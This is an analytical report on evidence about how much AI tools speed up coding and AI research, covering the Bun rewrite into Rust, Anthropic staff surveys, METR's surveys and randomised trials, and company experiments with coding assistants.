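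The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, Google Play, but this has not yet led to more use of software. Total usage of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of these stores or on the download site SourceForge. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

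This study does not cover internal software, but frontier AI companies use much of their code internally, to train models and run experiments. The drop from commits to usage may be smaller for internal software, because a training tool doesn't need to win customers in an app store. The tool still has to pass through stages that depend on people or scarce chips.

The two studies differ on why gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use, but could not separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested a fake model release in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect among the earliest adopters of Claude Code was stable for months, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that the gains grew more because of better models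 than because of practice. If so, the models Anthropic's staff gained access to that winter probably explain much of the company's jump from 2.5x to 5.8x.

### Single projects with very large speedups

Companies also publicise individual projects that AI finished many times faster than people would have. Each claim depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken.

Pichai's claim that a code migration was done six times faster compares engineers working with agents to engineers working alone a year earlier, according to IT Brief UK. But Google was already using AI for migrations by then, and its advertising division had estimated a 50% time saving on one such project in a January 2025 paper. If AI had already halved the time for this kind of work, the improvement over Google's best practice a year earlier would be about 3x. It is also unclear whether "faster" refers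 to calendar time or engineers' hours, and running many agents in parallel shortens calendar time much more than engineers' hours.

Anthropic compared its 800 fixes to four years of work by one engineer. That is 200 fixes a year, or a little under one per working day, which is plausible for someone fixing other people's bugs in unfamiliar code. The thousandfold fall in this class of errors is a better measure of the project's value. A human team would presumably have fixed only the few most common causes, so the relevant comparison is between that partial clean-up and the full one.

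The best-documented case is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation replaced 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days.

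Sumner spent about three hours with Claude agreeing rules for the translation and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Sixty-four Claude instances at a time then translated files, while others checked each change for errors. At first the instances kept interfering with each other's work, so Sumner banned certain commands. At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Bun's existing tests, which contain a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, showed whether the new version behaved like the old one.

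Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, which makes the AI version about 33 times faster in calendar time. The human estimate may be too low, since long rewrites often overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the example of a nine-month estimate that turns into more than two years. But Sumner had ruled out a human rewrite because Bun could not go a year without improvements for users. Without Claude, he would have kept the Zig code and tried to prevent errors with stricter coding rules. AI therefore made a better option practical, rather than saving a year of work that the team would otherwise have done.

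The new version seems to work. Claude Code has used it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that it starts 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise barely anyone had noticed the change. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Bun also shows why line counts mislead. The rewrite added more than a million lines but was meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged. Anthropic does not say whether its chart includes Bun's code. If it does, one project led by one person added all of those lines to the second quarter of 2026.

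All three projects had a clear goal, and in Bun's case software could check whether each step had succeeded. Much of AI research lacks such a check. Companies also choose which projects to publicise, so these cases are evidence of what AI can do on suitable work, but little evidence of what it does in an average week.

### Quality of the extra code

If AI-written code were much worse than human code, later repairs could cancel out the gain in volume. In the opinion of many Anthropic staff, who use Claude all day, its code is now as good as human code. The company's expectation that Claude's code will be better than human code within the year is also an opinion.

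Anthropic has more concrete evidence from code review. Its staff ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This suggests Claude can find mistakes expert engineers missed. But the company did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which matters because a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every bug. The test also does not measure how many bugs Claude introduces when it writes code.

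He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company with the 2x target. Each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and reversed about 1.4 times as many earlier changes, so the share of pull requests that were reversals declined slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of pull request, to 2.6 times their earlier number, and the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones made by AI.

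However, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. A stable rate of reversals is less reassuring when people examine less of the code, because some defects surface only months later. The researchers had no data on defects, incidents or how hard the code was to maintain.

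Public code from AI organisations gives a milder picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use. AI-written pull requests got less human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that the people who use AI most were getting less review anyway. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI. AI use that leaves no trace would make the comparison less reliable, and the companies' most important code is not public.

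Other research on quality is mixed. He and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found that the coding tool Cursor sped up open-source projects for a while but made their code more complex in the long run. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Anthropic could add better evidence than either, because it keeps records of its incidents and knows which lines Claude wrote. But its June essay did not report the rate of incidents per merged change before and after Claude took over most of the coding.

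## Staff surveys: how much faster employees say they work

In August 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude let them get 50% more done on average. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of the company's research staff estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Better models explain part of the rise, but Anthropic also asked a different question and surveyed a different group.

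Both answers are guesses, and they are hard to make well because an employee has to imagine a month of work without AI when she may not have worked that way for a year or more. She may answer an easier question instead, such as how long today's tasks would take by hand.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) published the August results on 2 December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. The company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The best Claude models at the time of the survey were Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

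On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%. They estimated that twelve months earlier they had used it in 28% of their work, with a gain of 20%. Anthropic called this a two- to threefold increase, which is true of the size of the gain. By these estimates, output rose 25% over the year, from 1.2 to 1.5 times the level without AI.

These averages come from coarse answers. In the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic's questionnaire for the study, staff chose between bands 20 points wide, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. The top band was anything over 100%, and 14% of respondents picked it. That band covered both people who had slightly more than doubled their output and people who had tripled it. Anthropic does not explain what number it used for this group in the average, and raising that number by 100 points would raise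 the average by 14 points. The 50% average could therefore be lower than what staff believed.

The baseline is also a little unclear. The lowest option was "I get less done than before", so some people may have compared their current work with their past work instead of with what they would get done today without Claude. An engineer in her second year at the company would have become faster anyway, so comparing with the past would overstate Claude's effect.

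Although respondents used Claude frequently, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Some may have counted only tasks that need no checking, while others may have included tasks that need light oversight. The most common daily use was debugging (55% of staff), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and building new features (37%).

In the interviews, engineers said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, that did not need to be very good, or that bored them. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. They usually kept high-level design and decisions that needed knowledge of the organisation. One would not use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do some work himself than to explain how his team's code fits together. Staff therefore got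 their gains on tasks they had picked as suitable, and those gains are not a good guide to the rest of their work.

People who used Claude more also reported larger gains. This could be because Claude helps, or because people whose work suits Claude use it more.

### Less time or more output

Anthropic asked its staff separately how Claude affected the time they spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. In almost every category, staff reported a small net decrease in time and a larger net increase in output.

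These answers are consistent because people were describing whole categories of work rather than single tasks. Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours a month on debugging and fixed 20 bugs. With Claude she spends 18 hours and fixes 27. She spends only 10% less time but fixes 50% more bugs per hour. The actual answers were on a five-point scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so nobody can calculate a percentage for any task from them.

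Time spent fell on average, and some staff saved a lot, but others spent significantly more time on the tasks they did with Claude. Several explained that they had to clean up Claude's code, or needed longer to understand code they had not written. Others spent the extra time on things they valued, such as more thorough testing, or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic suspects that the people who saved time gave Claude narrow tasks with results they could check quickly.

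It is also unclear what people did with the hours they saved. They might have taken on more engineering, reviewed Claude's output, or stopped work earlier, and only some of these would speed up the company.

Anthropic cited its merged pull requests per engineer per day as rough support for the 50% figure. These rose by 67% when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. But the two figures have different baselines. Staff were comparing their output with having no AI at all, whereas engineers could already use Claude in other ways before they got Claude Code. The 67% rise is better compared with the 25% rise that staff reported over the previous year, which is much smaller.

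The gap has several possible explanations. Staff may have underestimated their gains, or the extra pull requests may have been worth less than the earlier ones. The survey also included researchers, who merge less code. Other changes at the company may have contributed too, as they did at the one He and colleagues studied.

### Work that nobody would have done without Claude

Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, which the questionnaire defined as work that no one would have done without Claude. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand.

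If an engineer would have finished 100 units of work without Claude and now finishes 150, and both percentages below refer to output, then Claude helped with 59% of the 150 units, or 88.5. Of those, 27%, or 23.9 units, are work that nobody would have done otherwise. The remaining 126 or so units are work that somebody would have done eventually, a gain of 26% over the original 100, or about half the reported 50%.

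The result changes if the 59% refers to time. In that case the engineer spends 41% of her time without Claude and, if she works no faster then than before, produces 41 units. The other 109 units come from work with Claude, and 27% of that is about 29 units. Subtracting those from the total leaves about 121 units of work that already needed doing, a gain of 21%.

Neither calculation gives the value of the extra work, which is probably between zero and the value of ordinary work. If it is worth half as much, the gain in the first example is 38%. Some of it may be worth much more in the long run, since staff also built small tools that sped up other tasks. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to a problem. If one of those approaches led to a better model, it would be odd to value that approach less just because nobody would have tried it by hand.

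### What the transcripts add to the survey

Anthropic also compared staff sessions with Claude Code from February and August 2025. This evidence does not depend on employees' opinions of their own speed. In the table, a tool call is an action such as editing a file or running a command, and a human turn is a message from the person.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls without human input, average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
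| Human turns per session, average | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Estimated difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of use for new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of use for code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Claude was working for longer between messages, on harder tasks, and with less steering, which Anthropic thinks plausibly drove the productivity gains. The transcripts are good evidence that staff had changed how they used Claude, but they don't show how much time staff saved, because they don't record how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

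The company sampled sessions in proportion to use in each period, so it could measure changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total. This probably matters little for the direction of the trend. The share of new-feature work rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, so the amount would have fallen only if total use had dropped by more than 60%, which is very unlikely for a tool released as a research preview in February. A bigger problem is that the users may have changed. If the first people to try Claude Code did different work from those who joined later, the mix would have shifted even if each person kept using it the same way.

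The transcripts also show some of the extra work that staff described. About 8.6% of sessions in August involved what employees called "papercuts", small annoyances that people usually leave unfixed. This is much lower than the 27% figure for extra work, but that figure also includes extra experiments, which are not papercuts. On the team that trains Claude's base models, new features made up 54.6% of use, and much of that was extra experiments, which are closer to AI research than most of what the survey covers.

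METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covered 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time people had actually spent. The estimated saving ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. These figures cover only tasks done with Claude Code, so the effect on a whole working week would be smaller. The method also relies on a guess about work without AI, although the guess comes from a model instead of the person who did the work.

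### Who answered, and what could have swayed them

Of the 132 replies to Anthropic's August survey, 68 came from posts in internal Slack channels, which anyone could answer. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams chosen for variety, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic then interviewed the first 53 respondents who were willing. It acknowledges that people with strong views about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to answer.

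A low response rate can distort a survey's average considerably. If the 64 people who answered a direct message gained 50% on average and the 143 who ignored it gained 30%, the average for all 207 would be about 36%. Anthropic could have partly checked for this by comparing the Slack volunteers with the people who answered its direct messages, but it published one average for both groups.

The survey asked respondents for their name and team, so it was not anonymous. Staff at a company that sells Claude may not want to tell colleagues that it hardly helps them, which Anthropic lists as a possible bias. Respondents also gave the figures for a year earlier from memory. Those who now rely on Claude may remember using it less than they did, which would make the growth look larger.

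METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Anthropic argued that its own staff might do better, because METR had blamed the poor results partly on large codebases and unwritten knowledge, and Anthropic's staff said they avoided giving Claude that kind of work. This is a fair reason to expect a larger real gain at Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to trust its staff's estimates, because people who choose their tasks well can still misjudge how much time they save.

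Individual estimates also leave out effects on other people. One employee said that 80–90% of his questions now went to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to her less often, though she thought they learned faster. Nobody's answer about Claude would include the time this saves her, or the harm if junior staff end up with fewer mentors. Estimates of today's productivity also exclude the later harm to the company if engineers lose the skills they need to check Claude's work, which some of them worried about.

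### The March 2026 poll

In the poll behind Anthropic's 4x figure, the 130 research staff compared their output using Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, with what they would have produced without any AI model. The poll asked them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which partly addresses the problem in the August survey. But a researcher on such a project can still build a dashboard that she would never have made by hand, and may count the hours saved on it.

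Anthropic refers readers to section 2.3.5 of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card for the poll's method. METR (2026) describes it as a 130-person Slack poll that Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic wrote there that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. That figure is apparently a second summary of the same poll.

A geometric mean multiplies *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, so very large answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary average. For three answers of 1.5x, 4x and 40x, the ordinary average is about 15x, the geometric mean is about 6x and the median is 4x. At Anthropic, the geometric mean and the median were both about 4x, so the typical respondent reported about a fourfold gain, and a few very large answers can't account for the result.

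Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than employees reported. It suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about the definition or their own biases, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible and thinks a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

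The company did not say how much it meant by "somewhat lower." If Kwa's central estimate of around 2.5x for the following quarter is about right, 4x is 60% too high, a larger gap than that phrase suggests. However, Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents, so it leaves out other ways AI helps researchers, such as discussing ideas.

Anthropic calculated in the Mythos Preview card that even the speedup its staff reported would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because compute also limits research.

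### Asking staff whether Claude could replace a colleague

Anthropic's system cards also include a different kind of staff survey, in which the company asks employees how close a new model is to doing the job of an entry-level research scientist or engineer. It asks this because its safety policy treats an AI system that could substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers as a serious threshold.

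Eighteen people answered the survey about Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three more months of work on the software around it. Staff listed many weaknesses, including managing an ambiguous task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own results. Anthropic concluded that the model was not a replacement and was not on course to double the pace of progress.

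Eighteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Anthropic had picked these people at random, one "yes" out of 18 would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff holding that view. METR notes that the surveys in the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards also had fewer than 20 respondents each.

Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such conversations can correct misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result if the company questions only people whose answers were surprisingly high, because it will miss anyone who underrated the model. The company also has an interest in a lower count in this case.

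In the first weeks of internal use, staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and judged that the contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that staff overlooked.

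Staff answered similar questions in a longer survey for the Opus 4.7 card. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the survey was again about Mythos Preview, even though the card was for a weaker model. He saw an extreme gap between the answers about replacing an entry-level employee now and within three months. Most respondents did not expect a full replacement even then, but by his reading they gave the model nearly even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks.

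### Speed and value

METR thinks much of the trouble with these surveys comes from confusing speed with value. Its example is an academic who spends 10% of her week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so she can honestly report a 3.9x speedup. But without AI she would have skipped the website and done a little more research, so if the website matters little, AI has barely changed the value of her week.

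Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked one question about the speed of their work with AI and three about its value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to match the value of their previous month's work. For another, it asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

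Respondents didn't treat the questions as equivalent. METR had designed a third question, which asked what fraction of their work's value they could have delivered without AI, so that its reciprocal would roughly match the answer in months. Someone who answered two months should answer about one half. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people find it hard to keep these quantities clear in their minds even when a survey defines them carefully.

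| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Amount done in the same time | Average 1.5x | Anthropic |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | Median 1.4x to 2x | METR |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed on tasks | Median 3x | METR |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output on projects they would have worked on anyway | Median about 4x | Anthropic |
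| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic users of its most capable internal model | Productivity compared with no AI | About 12x | METR's November assessment |

The rows for Anthropic rise steeply, but they aren't directly comparable because the first came from a questionnaire and the others from quick Slack polls, and the people and models changed each time. METR's survey is a better guide to the trend because the same people answered the same question about value for three dates. They recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The recalled figure could be too low for the same reason as in Anthropic's August survey.

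METR's results also probably overstate the gains of technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and half of its sample regularly used Claude Code. Its own employees, who were much more likely to respond, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew about its earlier research on overestimation and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much or had tasks that suit AI less well.

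To check the highest claims, METR looked closely at seven people who reported a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases and was confident that both people were exaggerating. It had doubts about two more. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

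Another rough check is how much pay respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this broadly consistent with large gains but weak evidence of them, because the employer gets most of the benefit of an employee's extra output and some people offered more than their entire salary.

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the mistake in the website example. Respondents to the March poll were told to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have reduced this error. The remaining gap between 4x and METR's 2x could be partly due to Mythos Preview, which most people outside Anthropic could not use.

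METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about value, since they may have a more detached view than the people using the tools. A manager still has to guess what her team would have done without AI, but she sees which of the team's results the company used. METR (2026) had already argued in February that careful questions could make such surveys useful despite their biases, and was then planning to combine them with records of how people spend their time. METR would also like to ask respondents how much they would need to be paid to give up their AI tools, then take the tools away from some of them at random for a month. This would give respondents a reason to answer truthfully.

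## Controlled experiments on coding speed

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use chance to decide who may use AI, or on which tasks. This lets them observe work without AI instead of asking people to imagine it. METR would like to do this with its survey respondents by taking AI tools away from some of them at random. A trial also improves on counts of merged code, which compare this year with an earlier one when the staff and projects were different. Chance makes keen users and easy tasks about equally likely to be assigned to work with or without AI. With enough people or tasks, a difference too large for luck to explain must come from AI.

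Studies that randomly assign engineers to work with or without AI need many participants, because engineers differ so much in speed. Studies that randomise tasks instead can be smaller, because each engineer works both with and without AI and can be compared with herself. In both designs, participants know whether they may use AI, which can affect how they work and, as METR found, whether they take part.

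### Company trials of autocomplete tools

The earliest trials tested tools that now look old. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool. The Copilot users were 56% faster. But the researchers recruited their 95 participants on a freelancing platform, and about half earned less than $10,000 a year.

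*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Google meant to estimate AI's effect on professionals doing more realistic work. In June and July 2024, 96 Google engineers received the same task of extending ten files of unfamiliar code so that a fictional product would log its messages. Half switched on three AI features, including code completion, and half switched them off. The AI group took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the other group's 114.

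After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time developers took by 21%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so they could not quite rule out no effect. They acknowledge possible bias because they were Google staff testing Google's own tools.

Speed on a single assigned task is weak evidence of how much a developer gets done in a normal week. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) uses three field experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers before their colleagues. The researchers counted the pull requests of both groups.

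Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% after reminders several months later. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference in output between the groups to estimate the effect on people who used Copilot because of the invitation. For example, if 40% of the invited group start using Copilot and the group's output rises by 10%, the gain per user is 25%, assuming the invitation did not change the output of the rest.

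On this basis, pull requests rose by 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant on its own. The combined estimate was 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so anything from about 6% to 46% is plausible. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and including the incomplete data from it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed, since reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes, but a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded at Accenture.

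These results are now a poor guide to current tools because none of the experiments involved an agent that could work through a task alone. The more recent estimates of at least 1.5 times as many pull requests come from observational studies, in which developers chose when to start using agents. Microsoft's experiment ended early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted Copilot too.

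### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR tested AI tools with developers who knew their code extremely well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code.

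Developers listed real work their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of up to about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After finishing each task, they reported how long it had taken, including changes that reviewers asked for. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

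The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the forecasts made before the coin flips.

The developers had forecast the opposite, that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. METR also paid 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for accurate predictions. The economists expected savings of 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%.

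On these averages, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developer believed it had taken 48. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically. One likely reason is that they never did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the times. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, which could make it feel faster.

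The developers thought they were working at 1.25x their speed without AI but were working at 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's self-reports by the same factor would remove the 50% gain from August 2025 and reduce the 4x from March 2026 to about 2.7x. This is only an illustration, because the factor comes from 16 people using older models, and nobody knows whether the error is as large when the real gain is larger.

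The trial also shows how line counts mislead. When developers could use AI, they added 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. That comes to roughly 24% more lines per hour worked, even though their tasks took 19% longer.

### Why the developers were slower

METR labeled developers' activity in 74 usable screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and being idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

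The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better. Someone with five years on a project knows where a bug probably is, while the AI has to search a million lines of code without access to the project's unwritten rules. Google's engineers, by contrast, were working on code they had never seen. That difference could explain some of the gap between the two trials, although the tools and tasks also differed.

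Quentin Anthony, one of the 16, told the DX newsletter that the participants were strong developers and that the bigger issue was that some tasks did not suit the models. Becker and colleagues found little sign that the experiment had caused the slowdown. Developers who worked in their usual kind of editor were still 24% slower, and only 3 of 54 recordings showed someone using AI when it was not allowed. The researchers checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, but the sample was too small to be confident about any one of them.

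The result comes from an unusual setting and from models now several generations old. Becker and colleagues said AI could well speed up people on new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might do so even on mature projects. The overestimate will probably hold up longer as a finding, because better models don't give people a better way to judge their own speed.

### The follow-up, and developers who would not work without AI

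In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, including agents. The results it published in February 2026 cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who were also in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

| Trial | Participants and tools | Measure | Change with AI | Interval |
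|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Developers at three companies, Copilot | Pull requests per week | 26% more | About 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, Google's autocomplete and editing tools | Time on a set task | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, mostly Cursor with Claude | Time on their own tasks | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
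| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers, newer tools | Time on their own tasks | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers, newer tools | Time on their own tasks | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR does not trust the new estimates, mainly because a growing share of developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from the tools. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

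Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes and saves 4% on the other seven. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a 4% saving, although AI would have saved her 30% across all ten. METR thinks that this kind of selection did not affect most developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that its estimates of the speedup are probably a lower bound.

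The data had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. The finished work also differed in quality and in how many tests it included.

Some developers also took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents, so the time saved may not match the value gained. METR still thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly based on conversations with them, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

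METR is now redesigning the study. One option is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. Another is to go back to giving everyone the same task, which prevents developers from holding tasks back but is less like their real work. A third is to randomise developers instead of tasks, which would remove some of the bias in which tasks people submit, but would put off even more people who rely on AI and need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

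A new design also has to allow for developers who run several agents at once. METR (2026) found in its analysis of staff transcripts that the person with the largest estimated time saving averaged more than two main agents running at a time, while everyone else averaged between 1 and 1.5. A trial that assigns one task at a time could miss much of this person's gain.

Time on a task also leaves out some drawbacks of using AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed people's understanding. A developer who finishes sooner but does not understand the code may lose the time she saved when she next has to change it, and none of the trials in the table followed people long enough to test this.

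### Anthropic's reply to METR

Anthropic replied that its own staff may have learned what to delegate to Claude, which it said the METR trial had not accounted for.

METR's trial gave developers some choice, since they could decide not to use AI for any given task. They still used it in about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. If they had been good at judging when AI would help, they should have lost little time. Anthropic's staff had more practice, but METR saw no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

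Developers in the trial could not choose their work to suit AI after the coin flip. An engineer at Anthropic can give Claude several suitable jobs in a day and put off the others, so her overall gain may be much larger than a trial with a fixed list of tasks would measure. The follow-up somewhat supports Anthropic's argument, since developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. But such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial.

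Anthropic could test directly whether its engineers delegate well. They could sort upcoming tasks into those they would give to Claude and those they would do themselves, then flip a coin for each task to decide whether they may use Claude. If they delegate well, Claude should save them a lot of time on the first group and save little time or slow them down on the second. Anthropic has called for future studies to control carefully for task choice.

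### Researchers using unreleased models

No published experiment has measured how much a frontier company's own researchers gain from its newest unreleased models. METR's trials tested open-source developers using tools that anyone could buy. The Google trial tested the company's engineers, but on a short coding task with 2024 tools. An outside group would need the company's help to run such an experiment, and the company would have to withhold its best model from some of the people whose work it most wants to speed up.

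*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the randomised field experiments so far have only compared AI with no AI. Comparing two models would be easier, because fewer people have a reason to refuse if the control group keeps the previous model. Google's September 2025 trial compared two versions of Gemini in this way, but some developers still tried to get around it, and the published results did not cover how fast people worked.

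Such an experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next. If three successive models each made researchers 1.3 times as productive, they would end up about 2.2 times as productive as at the start, but errors in each step would also accumulate. Research is also harder to time than a bug fix, because a project can last months and depend on when chips are free.

The closest evidence on engineers at these companies has no control group. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built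 less or built things differently.

Kwa guesses that AI will double the overall pace of a company's research and development when its researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. More precise data would matter because current estimates fall on both sides of that level, with Kwa's at 2.5x and Anthropic's March poll at 4x. An error as large as the one METR measured in 2025 would be enough to explain the difference between the two estimates.

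## Usage records and ratings of AI work in research

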